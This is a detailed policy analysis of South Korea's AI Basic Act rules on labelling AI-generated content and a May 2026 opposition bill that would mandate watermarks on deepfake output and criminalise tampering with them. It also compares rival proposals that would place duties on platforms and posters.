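# South Korea's 2026 bill to require watermarks on AI-generated images, video and audio

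## How South Korea's AI Basic Act already requires AI content to be labelled

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it promotes the country's AI industry, but it also sets duties for AI companies. Article 31 requires them to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label what the AI produces. The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In May 2026, ten lawmakers from the People Power Party, the main opposition party, filed a bill to tighten the labelling rules.

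Some English texts call the AI Basic Act the Framework Act, including *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Act took more than four years to pass. Park (2026) recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that eleven earlier bills lapsed with the previous Assembly in 2024, and that a committee merged nineteen new ones into a single text that November. The chair of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee then urged members to pass the text and fix any unfinished parts later by amendment. Park, a law professor who sits on the presidential AI council, has pressed for such amendments, so this is a critic's account, but it largely agrees with what practising lawyers report about the wording of the labelling rules.

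Labelling went into the Act because of deepfakes. In August 2024, while the bills were still in committee, a senior official of the Ministry of Science and ICT told a public forum that the ministry was preparing a watermark rule to deal with fake news and deepfakes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. The official conceded that the law would be hard to enforce against services such as Telegram, which has no servers in Korea. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes a scandal that year in which Korean Telegram users made sexually explicit images with AI, mostly of underage girls. During the 2025 presidential election, held between the Act's passage and its entry into force, AI-generated photographs showed the candidate Lee Jae-myung bowing to a statue of Mao Zedong.

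*AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가* (정, 2026), an issue paper for the industry group Startup Alliance, lists two purposes for the labelling duty, which are to protect the user's right to know and to combat deepfakes and false information. It adds that companies broadly accept both aims even where they doubt the rules. Telling customers that content is AI-generated satisfies their right to know, but a notice on the screen where a deepfake is made does not reach the people who encounter it later. Many of the problems with Article 31 arise because its wording is better suited to informing customers than to protecting these other people.

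### Who has to label

Article 31 binds only "AI business operators", which the Act divides into developers and service operators. Developers create and provide AI, while service operators offer products or services built on a developer's AI. Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), a client note from a Korean law firm, names Naver (HyperCLOVA) and OpenAI (ChatGPT) as developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, as a likely service operator. One company can be both. The Act also covers foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or users in Korea.

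Under the Act, anyone who receives an AI product or service is a "user", and users have no duty to label AI content, even if they publish it. If a YouTuber makes a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, OpenAI has to label the clip it provides. Shin & Kim explain that the YouTuber is only a user and has no obligations under the Act, so the Act doesn't require the channel to tell viewers that the footage is artificial.

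The same distinction applies to commercial production. A company that develops software to make actors look younger is a developer, and a company that adapts the software and sells it to film-makers as a service is a service operator. Both have transparency duties. The film company that uses the service is a user and has no such duty, and neither do the streaming platform that shows the film or the platform's subscribers.

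A game studio can be either a user or a service operator, depending on how it uses AI. 문 (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*, reported on a seminar that the law firm Hwawoo held for game companies in August 2026. One of the firm's lawyers said that a studio may be only a user if it uses a commercial AI tool in-house, for example to draw concept art or write quest text. If the studio puts generative AI into the game itself, for instance in characters that talk with the player, it becomes a service operator and Article 31 applies.

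This boundary is less certain than the examples suggest, because part of it rests on the ministry's reading of the Act. The statute defines a service operator as someone who provides AI products or services "by use of" a developer's AI. As Park explains, lawyers had taken those words to cover businesses that use AI for their own purposes, such as a company that screens job applicants with it. The ministry worried about burdening every industry at once, so its guidance excludes companies that use AI internally to develop their own products, as well as those that sell what an AI generated. Park thinks the literal wording supports the broader reading and notes that the guidance does not bind the courts. A film studio that sells AI-made footage is therefore a user under the guidance, but a judge could disagree. There is no such doubt about a private person who posts a deepfake. Park places end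 users outside the Act and attributes most deepfakes to them, though without giving a figure.

### What Article 31 requires

Article 31(1) requires a company that offers a product or service using generative AI or "high-impact" AI to tell users beforehand that it runs on such AI. High-impact AI means systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in fields listed in the Act, including hiring, loan decisions and medical devices. Article 23(1) of the enforcement decree, the presidential order that fills in the Act's details, lets the company give this notice in many ways, including in the terms of service, on the screen, in the manual or on a sign in the shop. Park questions whether such a general disclosure amounts to advance notice. The notice also concerns the service rather than any particular image, so it doesn't inform people who see the image elsewhere.

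Article 31(2) requires a company that provides generative AI, or a product or service built on it, to indicate that generative AI produced the output. The requirement covers text as well as pictures and sound, and applies equally to a cartoon and a convincing fake. The paragraph does not specify what form the indication should take.

Article 31(3) is stricter and covers what lawyers in Korea call deepfake output, meaning artificial sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality. The company must notify users or label the output in a way that lets them clearly recognise that an AI system made it. The definition is wider than the everyday sense of "deepfake" because the output does not have to show a real person or be intended to deceive. On its wording, it covers even a photorealistic picture of an imaginary kitchen.

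If the deepfake output is an artistic or creative work, or part of one, the company must still give notice but may do so in a way that does not interfere with exhibiting or enjoying the work. The ministry's guidance would let the label appear at a different time from the main content, or take a form that the audience cannot see. Article 31 itself contains no test of what counts as artistic. This matters in practice because the company that must apply the label runs the tool and may know little about how the customer plans to use the result.

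Park regards the overlap between paragraphs (2) and (3) as a drafting error. A realistic generated video falls under both, and they impose much the same requirement. The more serious complaint is that the Act directs notices at users. The user of an image generator is the person who typed the request and already knows that the picture is AI-generated, while the people a fake might fool are not users. European Union law, by contrast, puts the duty to disclose deepfakes on the business that deploys the AI system.

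According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), the decree also lets a company skip all or part of the notice and labelling where the use of AI is already apparent, for example from the product's name, the text on the screen or the output itself. The same applies to AI that a company uses only for its own internal business.

### Three kinds of mark

Article 23(2) of the decree lets a company label ordinary generative output with a method that people can perceive or one that machines can read. If it chooses a machine-readable method, it must also give at least one notice in text or speech. According to Park, the chair of the Assembly's science committee told the ministry to add this notice. Park sees little sense in forcing it on people who already know that they are using AI.

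The decree's two options rely on three techniques. A visible label is a logo, a line of text or a spoken notice that a person can see or hear without any tool. A Sora logo marks a clip as AI-generated, much as a channel logo in the corner of a television picture identifies the channel.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or the sound. For example, the software that generates an image can shift the brightness of thousands of pixels by amounts too small for people to notice, in a pattern that a detector designed to look for it can find.

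A metadata label is a record of origin stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. Phones similarly save the date and camera model with a photo, and these details appear only when somebody opens the file's properties. An invisible watermark is embedded in the image itself. The decree counts both as machine-readable and treats them as interchangeable.

Article 23(3) of the decree sets a separate rule for deepfakes. Users must be able to check the notice or label easily by sight, by hearing or with software, and companies must take account of the age and the physical and social circumstances of their main users. Under the ministry's guidance, people must be able to perceive the label themselves, so a hidden mark that only software can read is not enough, despite the article's mention of software. Lawyers interpret the rule the same way in their summaries.

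### Inside the service and outside it

The science ministry issued that guidance, a set of transparency guidelines, in January 2026, after companies complained that they could not work from the Act and the decree alone. The guidelines are not binding, but they contain the distinction that matters most in daily practice, between output that stays inside a service and output that leaves it.

When people view AI output within the service, a label in the interface is enough. A chatbot can open with a notice or keep a logo in the chat window. If space is short, an explanation can appear when the user hovers over an icon. A voice assistant can play a notice before use and need not repeat it with every answer. In a game, an AI character's name or first line of dialogue can show that it is AI, and a notice at login can cover AI voices. A document-writing program needs a logo on the screen and a notice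 before use, but it need not label each passage it drafts.

Once the service lets people download or share the output, the interface no longer counts. The company must label the file itself, even if the user has already seen a notice on the screen. The methods vary with the type of file, and Shin & Kim set them out from the guidelines:

| Output that leaves the service | Ordinary generative output | Deepfake output |
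|---|---|---|
| Image | A logo in the picture; or an invisible watermark or metadata label, plus one notice at download | A label that people can see |
| Video | A logo on part of the screen or a notice at the start; or an invisible watermark or metadata label, plus one notice at download | A logo, or something equivalent, throughout the AI-generated part |
| Audio | A short spoken notice at the start; or an audio watermark or metadata label, plus one notice at download | A notice that people can hear |
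| Text or code | A line in the document's header, the file's metadata, or a comment in the code | Not in the guidelines' examples |

The rule for deepfake video is the most demanding of these. Shin & Kim's English summary describes a label that runs for the entire playback, but the Korean original, *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), refers more exactly to the entire AI-generated section. On this reading, if ten seconds of an otherwise genuine interview are synthetic, the logo has to stay up for those ten seconds.

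The rules treat a cartoon and a lifelike video differently. If someone downloads a cartoon dragon from an image generator, the company can comply by writing a metadata label into the file and showing one line of text at the moment of download. People who later come across the dragon on social media will see no label. If the same person generates a lifelike video of a street fire, the company must put a logo on the footage for as long as the generated fire is on screen, and later viewers will see the logo if it is still there. The guidelines do not require the company to add a hidden, machine-readable mark to the video as a backup, so the more dangerous of the two files may carry only a visible label.

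The guidelines partly fill a gap in the Act by requiring a label in the exported file. The label is therefore meant for people who later come across the picture rather than the person who made it. Park describes this change as the ministry working around mistakes in the Act. The requirement has a weak legal basis, however, because Articles 31(2) and (3) do not mention downloads or distinguish between an interface and a file. The May 2026 bill would add a requirement to the statute for a mark in the generated file.

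Some cases remain unsettled. At the Hwawoo seminar, game companies asked whether a screenshot from a game with AI scenery needs a label, since the player can save and share it. The firm's lawyer thought it did not, because a screenshot only records play. The lawyer added that a general notice on the loading screen or in the terms of service should give the company an adequate defence, provided it also keeps a log of its AI use. This is a law firm's advice to prospective clients, not a ruling, and it seems to conflict with the guidelines, under which a notice on the screen does not excuse an unmarked export.

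### Fines and the grace period

A company that breaks these rules can receive an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars), which an authority imposes without a criminal conviction. Lee argues that this sum would mean little to most medium-sized and large companies.

If a company breaches the labelling duties, the ministry can issue a corrective order under Article 40(3), and can fine the company only if it disobeys that order, according to Shin & Kim. Article 43(1) allows a fine for only three failures, which BKL, another Korean law firm, lists in a legal update: not giving the advance notice, not appointing a representative in Korea when the Act requires a foreign company to have one, and not complying with a corrective order.

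A company that fails to mention AI in its terms of service risks an immediate fine, while one whose image generator produces thousands of unlabelled deepfakes can avoid a fine by fixing the problem when the ministry orders it to. Commentary often overlooks this difference. Lee, discussing the sexualised pictures that xAI's model Grok made from ordinary photographs in January 2026, writes that the Act would only require a watermark and fine xAI up to 30 million won if the label were missing. Under Article 43, xAI could be fined only if it defied an order from the ministry.

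Neither step is likely for now. Before the Act took effect, the ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would suspend fact-finding investigations and fines. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* reported that the grace period covers the transparency duties, and quoted the ministry as calling watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes. Shin & Kim add that corrective orders are also suspended. The ministry may still investigate serious cases, such as those involving loss of life or human rights violations. The grace period was still running in August 2026, when 문 reported on the Hwawoo seminar, and it cannot end before late January 2027.

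When the lawmakers filed their bill, the labelling duties were four months old and the ministry had put off their routine enforcement, so there was not yet a record of fines or orders to show whether the existing rules work. The duties and the fines apply only to AI business operators. Shin & Kim observe that the Act therefore provides no legal basis for penalising a user who crops out the logo or strips the metadata before posting a file.

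## What the May 2026 bill would change, and its sponsors' case

On 11 May 2026, nearly four months after the AI Basic Act took effect, Rep. Kim Dai-sik and nine other lawmakers filed a bill to amend it. The bill would require AI companies to watermark the realistic sound, images and video their systems generate, and anyone who damaged, forged or altered the watermark could go to prison. The law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종, 2026) summarizes the bill and its sponsors' reasons in a weekly digest of Assembly filings.

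All ten sponsors belong to the People Power Party, which has been in opposition since Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025. *Korean bill seeks strict watermark mandate on AI-generated content* (Jung, 2026), a Korea Times report, correctly calls it the main opposition party, but Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, calls it the ruling party. The Democratic Party also holds a majority in the National Assembly, so Kim's bill cannot pass without Democratic Party votes.

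The digest lists the bill under the Assembly's Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee, though Kim was on the Education Committee at the time, according to Digital Today. Neither the bill's number nor any action the science committee has taken on it since May is confirmed. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine later amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August, seven of them already before the same committee. Two of the nine would narrow or divide the labelling duty, and one of those comes from a member of Kim's own party, Ahn Cheol-soo. The committee merged nineteen bills into the original Act in 2024, and if it merges the amendments too, little of Kim's wording may survive.

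### The watermark clause and the tampering offence

The bill would add the watermark requirement to Article 31(3), the existing rule for deepfake output. Companies can currently comply by notifying users or labelling the output, and the rule doesn't specify where the notice or label should go. The bill would require them to insert "codes, letters or symbols" into the output itself, so an on-screen notice would no longer be enough. 법무법인 세종's digest describes the result as an invisible or visible watermark.

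The bill would change the rule only for AI output that is hard to tell from reality, which Article 31(3) covers. It would not change Article 31(2), the existing rule for ordinary output, which would still apply to a downloaded cartoon dragon. The bill is therefore narrower than its press coverage suggests, and Jung's headline refers to AI-generated content in general.

The ban on tampering appears to belong in Article 31(4), which lists damaging, forging and altering the notice or label. Altering would cover, for instance, changing a logo so that it names a different tool. Forging means making a false mark, and may extend to putting an AI watermark on genuine footage, which would help a politician caught on camera dismiss the recording as synthetic. The verb "remove" is not on the list, although Jung says the bill criminalises removal.

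Article 31 currently imposes duties only on AI business operators. The bill's tampering ban would apply to anyone, so it would be the first labelling rule in the Act to bind users of AI services and people who have never used one but come across a marked file.

The penalty, set out in a new Article 42(2), would be up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won (about 13,500 US dollars). It would be a criminal penalty, because the contents list of the official translation by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) places the Act's penalty provisions in Article 42 and administrative fines in Article 43. The maximum fine for a tamperer would be lower than the 30 million won that a company can owe for breaching its duties, but the company's fine carries no criminal record or risk of prison.

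Neither the digest nor the press reports mention a new penalty for a company that leaves the watermark out. The company would presumably still face a corrective order from the ministry, and an administrative fine if it disobeys. The bill would therefore penalize a person who crops out a watermark more heavily than a company that never applied one.

Timing could widen that difference. Under its grace period, the science ministry has suspended investigations and fines until at least late January 2027, but police and prosecutors would handle the new offence. If the Assembly passed the bill quickly and set no later start date for the offence, individuals could be prosecuted for damaging marks while companies still faced no fines for omitting them.

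| | Present rules | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mark on deepfake output goes | The Act does not specify; the guidelines require it in any file that leaves the service | In the output itself, by statute |
| Form of that mark | One that people can see or hear, under the guidelines | An invisible or visible watermark made of codes, letters or symbols |
| Cartoons and other ordinary output | A label that people can perceive, or a machine-readable one plus a notice | No change |
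| Damaging, forging or altering a mark on deepfake output | No penalty under the Act | A crime for anyone: up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won |
| Company that leaves the mark out | Corrective order, then an administrative fine of up to 30 million won | No new penalty reported |
| Posting a copy that has lost its mark | No duty under the Act | No duty under the Act |

### The sponsors' argument

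Kim and the other sponsors first argue that a caption beside an AI-generated video informs only the service's own customer. The caption is part of the service's screen, so it is lost when the customer saves the video, or when somebody else takes a screenshot, crops the picture or edits it into a longer clip. People who come across the video later see it, in the lawmakers' words, "as if it were created by a human or depicted real events."

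These later viewers need the label most, and the more convincing the video is, the less they can tell from the picture that it is AI-generated. The sponsors attribute the problem to the Act, which in their view does not specify what must carry the notice.

The sponsors' other complaint, as Jung explains it, is that the law does not clearly treat people further down the chain as violators when they remove a label. Shin & Kim and Digital Today go further and find no basis for punishing them under the present Act. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, told Digital Today that lawmakers still have to address the lack of sanctions for ordinary users who delete or damage deepfake watermarks.

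The bill's requirement to put a mark in the file and its ban on tampering depend on each other. The ban would have little to protect if the label appeared only on the service's screen, because the copies that circulate would never have had a mark. Without the ban, people who want to deceive could remove the mark freely, and only honest users would keep it. Only the two together give viewers some reason to rely on marks and investigators something to look for.

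There is some evidence that people remove watermarks. Digital Today reports that instructions for doing so are spreading on social media and YouTube, and that some need only the tools built into Windows and Mac computers. Before the bill appeared, companies were already asking whether a label can last once content is distributed, according to 정's Startup Alliance paper. 정 also warns that companies may comply formally without preventing much harm. The sponsors and the companies therefore largely agree that labels get lost, but disagree about what to do.

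Digital Today reports the bill alongside police figures on sexual deepfakes. Police recorded 1,827 deepfake sex crimes and 1,438 arrests between November 2024 and October 2025, and the number of cases they detected rose by half from the year before. These figures show that the harm is serious and growing. They are weaker support for a watermark law, since they do not cover how many of the images ever carried a label or whether a label would have reduced the harm to victims. A sexual image of a real classmate humiliates her even if it carries an AI logo. The arrests also show that Korean law already punishes this use of deepfakes, though it has no penalty for tampering with the mark itself. The sponsors' argument works best for fakes that cause harm because people believe them, such as an invented disaster or a forged speech.

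### How much of this the rules already require

Jung writes that most services satisfy the current law with a small caption or icon inside their own interface. That fits the wording of the Act and may describe what companies do, though Jung gives no survey. But it does not fit the transparency guidelines, which since January have required a label in any file that leaves the service and call for a logo throughout the AI-generated part of a deepfake video. A company that follows the guidelines already does most of what the watermark clause would require.

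The clause would matter for a company that doesn't mark its files. It can now argue that Article 31(3) requires only that users clearly recognise the output as artificial, that its user is the person who made the video, and that this person saw the caption. The guidelines contradict this reading, but they are not binding. If the company challenged an order to mark its files in court, the ministry would have to defend a requirement that the Act doesn't mention. With the bill in force, the order would have a basis in the statute, and the ministry could not drop the requirement by revising its guidelines.

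The government could also require a mark in exported files by adding a sentence to the Act's enforcement decree, which would not need the Assembly's approval. The decree is binding, unlike the guidelines, and its Article 23(3) already regulates how companies label deepfake output. But a court might find that the decree had gone beyond the Act, because Article 31(3) of the Act refers to informing users, and most people who see an exported file are not users of the service. An amendment would remove that risk, which is a better argument for the watermark clause than the claim that nothing now requires a mark in the file.

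Companies are evidently still unsure how to comply after eight months of guidance. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reported in late September that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the AI Basic Act, 212 of them about the transparency duty. A clear rule in the statute might help, but companies also need to know which marks count and in which files, and the guidelines cover those points in much more detail than the bill does.

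The tampering offence would need a statute, because Korean law does not allow guidelines or a decree to create a crime. No provision of the AI Basic Act now prohibits users from removing a mark, whatever their reason, so the offence would change the law even if every company already followed the guidelines. Vague drafting would do the most harm in this clause, because a person who misreads it could be convicted, while a company that misreads the watermark clause gets a corrective order and a chance to fix its product.

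### What the wording leaves unclear

It is unclear whether the bill allows an invisible mark. Digital Today describes the required mark as one "that users can clearly identify," but the digest's summary allows an invisible watermark, which nobody can identify without a detector. The two descriptions may be compatible, because the decree lets users check a deepfake label "with software". A hidden mark might then satisfy the bill if the company also offered an easy way to read it. The bill may also simply let the company choose between a visible and an invisible mark.

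If the bill lets companies choose between visible and invisible watermarks, it could weaken protection against deepfakes. The guidelines accept only marks that people can perceive for deepfake output. A company that didn't want to put a logo on its customers' videos could argue that the Assembly had since allowed either kind, and that non-binding guidance cannot take that choice away. The videos would then carry no label that customers or later viewers could see. The ministry could try to preserve the visible label through the decree, but the sponsors could avoid the problem by writing "invisible and visible" instead of "invisible or visible".

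It is unclear whether a metadata label would satisfy the bill. Such a label is code carried in the file, which fits Jung's description of where the mark must go, but the bill calls for a mark in "the output itself", and metadata is not part of the picture. Taking a screenshot creates a new file without the original's metadata, so a metadata label would fail in the first situation the sponsors complain about.

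The summary doesn't mention whether the offence requires intent. Under the general rule in Korea's Criminal Act, an act is a crime only if the person knew what they were doing, unless a statute also punishes negligence. Somebody who unknowingly destroys a hidden watermark by compressing a video should therefore not be guilty of the offence.

The harder case is someone who knowingly removes the mark with no wish to deceive. A teacher might trim a logo from a generated picture because it covers part of a diagram, then tell the class that the picture is artificial. The teacher intended to remove the mark, and the summary mentions no other intent requirement. The Criminal Act's offences on electronic records, which use the same Korean terms for forging and altering (위작 and 변작), offer a narrower model because they require an aim of causing errors in the handling of affairs. A similar clause in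 the bill could limit the crime to people who mean to pass the content off as real. That would exclude the teacher and still cover the people the sponsors have in mind, but prosecutors would also have to prove this intent.

The sponsors cite cropping as one way labels disappear, but it fits poorly with their list of verbs. Cutting the corner off a picture removes the logo, and a court could well call that damage to the label. A screenshot that leaves out the logo is more doubtful, because it creates an unmarked copy while the original file and its mark remain unchanged.

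The offence would miss the most common ways of losing a label if it excludes cropping and screenshots. But if it covers them whenever the person notices the logo, people who reshape a clip to fit a phone screen could be committing a crime. It is also unclear whether the offence covers platforms that lose a mark when they automatically convert uploaded videos. The published summary contains no exception for any of these cases. Adding "remove" to the list of prohibited acts would settle the question about cropping, but it would increase the need for a rule about the person's purpose.

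The uncertainty extends to games. Hwawoo lawyer Jeong Ho-seon said at the firm's seminar that perfectly watermarking a whole game in real time is close to technically impossible because a game combines so many elements, 문 reported. If a game generates realistic scenery as people play, the scenery may count as deepfake output, and the bill would then seem to require a mark in the scenery itself. The studio could no longer rely on the general loading-screen notice that Jeong recommended. Players who saved and cropped a picture might also have to worry about the tampering ban.

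The bill almost certainly does not cover text. Article 31(3) concerns sound, images and video, and although the Korean wording adds "and the like", a court would have to read that phrase very broadly to include a written article. AI-written text stays under Article 31(2), which the bill does not amend. The watermark clause would therefore not apply to a fake news report in which only the text was AI-generated, and the tampering ban, which protects the marks on deepfake output, would not stop anyone from deleting the header line that identifies the report as AI-generated. Both provisions would apply to a realistic AI-generated photograph in the same report.

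The summary does not say whether the exception for art would survive. Article 31(3) now lets companies label artistic or creative works in a way that does not spoil the audience's enjoyment, and the bill would amend that paragraph. If the sponsors mean to replace only the main rule, the exception stays, but companies would also have to put the mark in the work itself. An invisible watermark would let them do this without spoiling the audience's enjoyment, since it leaves the film or picture looking the same. This may be the best reason for the bill to mention invisible marks. If the sponsors mean to replace the whole paragraph, film-makers who use AI tools might have to choose between a hidden mark and a logo on the screen, depending on how the first of these uncertainties is resolved.

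A production company that buys generated footage is a user, so it has no duty to label the finished film, but it could still commit the new tampering offence by editing the supplier's mark out of a shot. Post-production consists largely of cropping, re-colouring and re-encoding footage, any of which might affect a mark. The exception, if it survives, governs how companies apply labels, and it is far from clear that it would excuse a customer who removes one for artistic reasons.

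### One video under both sets of rules

Suppose a man uses an online video generator to make a lifelike clip of a street fire and downloads it. A woman who receives the clip crops out the logo in the corner. A third person finds the cropped version in a group chat and reposts it publicly as news from a real district of Seoul.

Under the present rules, only the company that runs the generator has a labelling duty. Under the guidelines, it should have put a logo on the clip for as long as the generated fire is on screen. If it did, it has complied and is not responsible for the later loss of the logo. If it didn't, the ministry could order it to correct the product and fine it for refusing, although the grace period has put investigations and fines on hold. The man who made the clip is a user and has no duty to label it. Neither the woman who crops it nor the person who reposts it breaks the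 AI Basic Act. Other laws might apply to a false report of a fire, but they would apply equally if the footage were an old recording from another city.

The bill would make the company's duty to mark the file statutory. The man would still not have to label or announce anything, as long as he left the mark alone. The woman's position would change most, because she could face up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won if cropping out a logo counts as damaging it and she knew the logo was there to identify AI content. The penalty might apply even if she only wanted a square picture and didn't mean to fool anyone.

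The Act would still not cover the third person, who made the false claim about Seoul and spread it to the people who believed it. Reposting a clip that has already lost its mark is not damaging, forging or altering, and the bill creates no duty to check a video or label it again. If the reposter had asked the woman to crop the clip, prosecutors might treat the reposter as an accomplice, but finding it in a group chat is not enough.

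The outcome also depends on the type of watermark the company used, which none of the three people chose. The company could have relied on the bill's reference to invisible watermarks and hidden a signal in the pixels instead of adding a logo. If the woman had then cropped the picture in the same way and the signal had survived, she would have damaged no mark and committed no offence, even though the clip reaching the group chat would look the same as before, a fire with no label. Someone with the right detector could still establish that the fire is artificial, but people scrolling past the repost would have no reason to check.

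## The case for putting duties on platforms and people who post

Neither the AI Basic Act nor Kim's bill requires the platform that carries the reposted street-fire clip to look for AI content or keep its labels in place. Some lawmakers and lawyers regard this as the main gap in the law. They argue that deepfakes do their harm where people post and share them, so the law should bind platforms and posters as well as the AI companies that make the files.

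The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Presides Over Ministry Work Reports* (2026) reports that President Lee Jae-myung asked officials on 16 July 2026 whether someone who reuses only the unlabelled parts of a marked AI video has to label the result. An official confirmed that the AI Basic Act imposes no such duty.

Most of the bills that would close this gap amend a different law, the Act on Promotion of Information and Communications Network Utilization and Information Protection. This law, usually called the Network Act, regulates online platforms and what people post on them.

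### Cho In-cheol's bill

Cho In-cheol, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science committee, announced a Network Act bill in January 2026, the week the AI Basic Act took effect. Digital Today reports that the bill would require anyone who posts AI-generated content they made or edited to label it. Users could not arbitrarily remove or damage labels, and platforms would have to maintain and manage the labels on content they carry. Cho called the bill a supplement to the AI Basic Act, which in his view covers only the companies that develop AI.

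A later Digital Today report adds that only platforms above a certain size would have to support watermarks and take technical measures to stop people from damaging, forging or altering them. Violations would carry an administrative fine of up to 10 million won (about US$6,700). The report doesn't say how the fines would differ between platforms and individuals.

"Support" probably means things like asking uploaders whether they used AI, showing their answer beside the video, and keeping metadata when the platform converts the file. Under Cho's bill, the platform should prevent marks from being lost in conversion, whereas Kim's bill leaves the platform's position unclear.

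Under Cho's bill, the man who generated the street fire would have to label the clip if he posted it. The woman who cropped out the logo would break the ban on removing labels. If she posted the cropped version, she would have to label it again because she had edited AI content. This duty to relabel answers the president's question, and it applies whether or not cropping counts as "damaging" a mark.

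The bill might still miss the person who reposts the clip as news from Seoul, because the reported duty covers people who directly make or edit such content, and this person did neither. The platform must maintain labels, but the copy it receives has none. This gap would close only if "manage" were read broadly, to require platforms to find unlabelled AI content and mark it themselves, which would be far more expensive.

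Part of the package covers advertising. The media regulator, the Broadcasting Media Communications Commission, could ask platforms for temporary corrective measures before the official review committee ruled on an item. It could do so when another agency, such as the food and drug ministry, requested it and there was a serious risk to life or property. A companion bill would add false AI advertisements for medicines, cosmetics and medical devices to the items the committee can review quickly in writing.

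Cho's office also obtained figures showing that the review body examined 23,107 sexual deepfake videos in 2024, up from 1,913 in 2021, according to Digital Today. Like the police figures, these show the scale of the problem but not whether labels would reduce it.

### The June bill and the others

Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, lists another Network Act bill, No. 2219336, with provisions on preserving AI labels. The bill was filed on 18 June 2026 and was listed as under deliberation that month. Its sponsor and detailed terms are unconfirmed. The database classifies it as affecting messaging services and AI developers as well as platforms that host users' posts. If the bill's text matches this classification, it could apply to the group chat where the cropped fire clip was circulating.

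Support for duties on people who post crosses party lines. When the government announced its own labelling plan in December 2025, Jeon Yong-gi of the Democratic Party and Kim Sang-hoon and Park Jung-hoon of the People Power Party had already sponsored bills containing the duty (The Asia Business Daily, *Government to Block Fake AI Doctor Ads*, 2025). In March 2026, Park Seong-hoon, also of the People Power Party, proposed fines for missing AI labels in a Network Act bill (배, *박성훈 의원, ‘엉터리 AI’ 제동*, 2026).

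### Lee Seong-yeob's "distributor" and Park Ji-yeon's separate law

A platform that only hosts a clip made with someone else's generator is neither a developer nor a service operator under the AI Basic Act. Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob told Digital Today that the law therefore leaves platforms such as YouTube unregulated, and suggested adding a legal category of "distributor".

A new category for distributors could carry its own duties. A distributor can't watermark a file when it is generated, but it can leave an existing watermark intact and show viewers what it means. The law would need to define "distributor" carefully, because Professor Lee means platforms, while participants at the president's July meeting applied the word to individuals who crop and repost videos. A duty to preserve metadata makes sense for YouTube but very little sense for someone forwarding a clip to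 relatives.

Park Ji-yeon, who heads the technology and media group at the law firm BKL, also argued at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026 that the statute should define each company's responsibilities, because the company that must apply a label and the company that can keep it in place are now different businesses (홍, 2026, *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*). Social networks and streaming services have no clear duty to preserve labels. Park wants to create one through a separate law rather than an amendment to the AI Basic Act.

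A separate law would keep the AI Basic Act focused on companies that supply AI, and could let the regulator that already deals with platforms enforce their duties. But it would add a second set of definitions. If the two laws defined "AI-generated" differently, a platform might have to preserve a label that no AI company was required to apply, or label a file that arrived without one.

### The government's plans

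The government has wanted labels on platforms since at least 2024. That year the media regulator's predecessor was preparing a system that would ask users of large services such as Naver and Kakao to confirm whether the photos and videos they uploaded were AI-generated. The Asia Business Daily's *Nakao AI Content to Get 'Tags'* reported that the system would cover KakaoTalk chat windows as well as blogs, and that the industry asked for more time.

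Prime Minister Kim Min-seok revived the idea on 10 December 2025, mainly in response to advertisements in which AI-generated doctors recommend food and medicines. An official told The Asia Business Daily that labelling would probably start with a checkbox for users to indicate at upload whether their content was AI-generated. The ban on removing labels would apply to platform users.

News reports differ on what platforms would have to do. The Asia Business Daily reported that they would have to tell people who post how and when to label. Kim Tong-Hyung (2025), in *South Korea to require advertisers to label AI-generated ads*, reported for the Associated Press that platforms would be responsible for making sure advertisers complied. A platform could meet the first duty with a notice on the upload page, but it would have to check the advertisements to meet the second.

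Kim Tong-Hyung also reports that the food and drug ministry counted more than 96,700 illegal online advertisements for food and pharmaceutical products in 2024, up from about 59,000 in 2023. The count covers illegal advertisements of every kind, so it doesn't measure how many used AI or would have been lawful with a label.

The plan is behind schedule. Officials wanted the labelling rule in force in early 2026, and the media regulator aimed to have the Network Act revised by the middle of the year. In July the regulator told the president only that a bill on people who damage or delete labels was before the Assembly. He replied that watching the Assembly was not enough and told the agency to set a direction and seek cooperation. In September the agency announced that it would pursue labelling at the distribution stage through portals and platforms, according to Edaily's *플랫폼 의무 커진다* (2026).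 In November Park Ji-yeon still described the duty as missing.

The regulator is also drafting an AI user protection law. At a policy forum on 30 November, the head of the drafting group presented rules on addictive chatbots, AI agents that act for a user, and manipulative design, but *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (서, 2026) mentions no labelling duty for people who post. Companies at the forum were already worried about overlap with existing laws.

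Advertising rules have moved faster. Since 1 June 2026 the Fair Trade Commission's guidelines have required clear disclosure when an AI-generated "virtual person" endorses a product (Chambers, *KFTC Amends Regulations and Guidelines on AI-Related Advertising*, 2026). The December plan went further, with a promise to ban AI-generated experts from recommending food, medicines and cosmetics. On 23 June the commission also proposed that businesses substantiate advertising claims about the AI in their products, which has little to do with labelling deepfakes.

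An advertising rule is easier to write because it applies to a business with something to sell. Existing advertising law also allows fines of up to 2% of related sales, so the penalty can rise with sales, whereas the AI Basic Act and Cho's bill set fixed maximums. But an advertising rule would not cover a fake disaster or forged speech posted by someone who isn't selling anything. In December, officials left the Assembly to decide whether the wider duty should cover all AI content or only advertisements.

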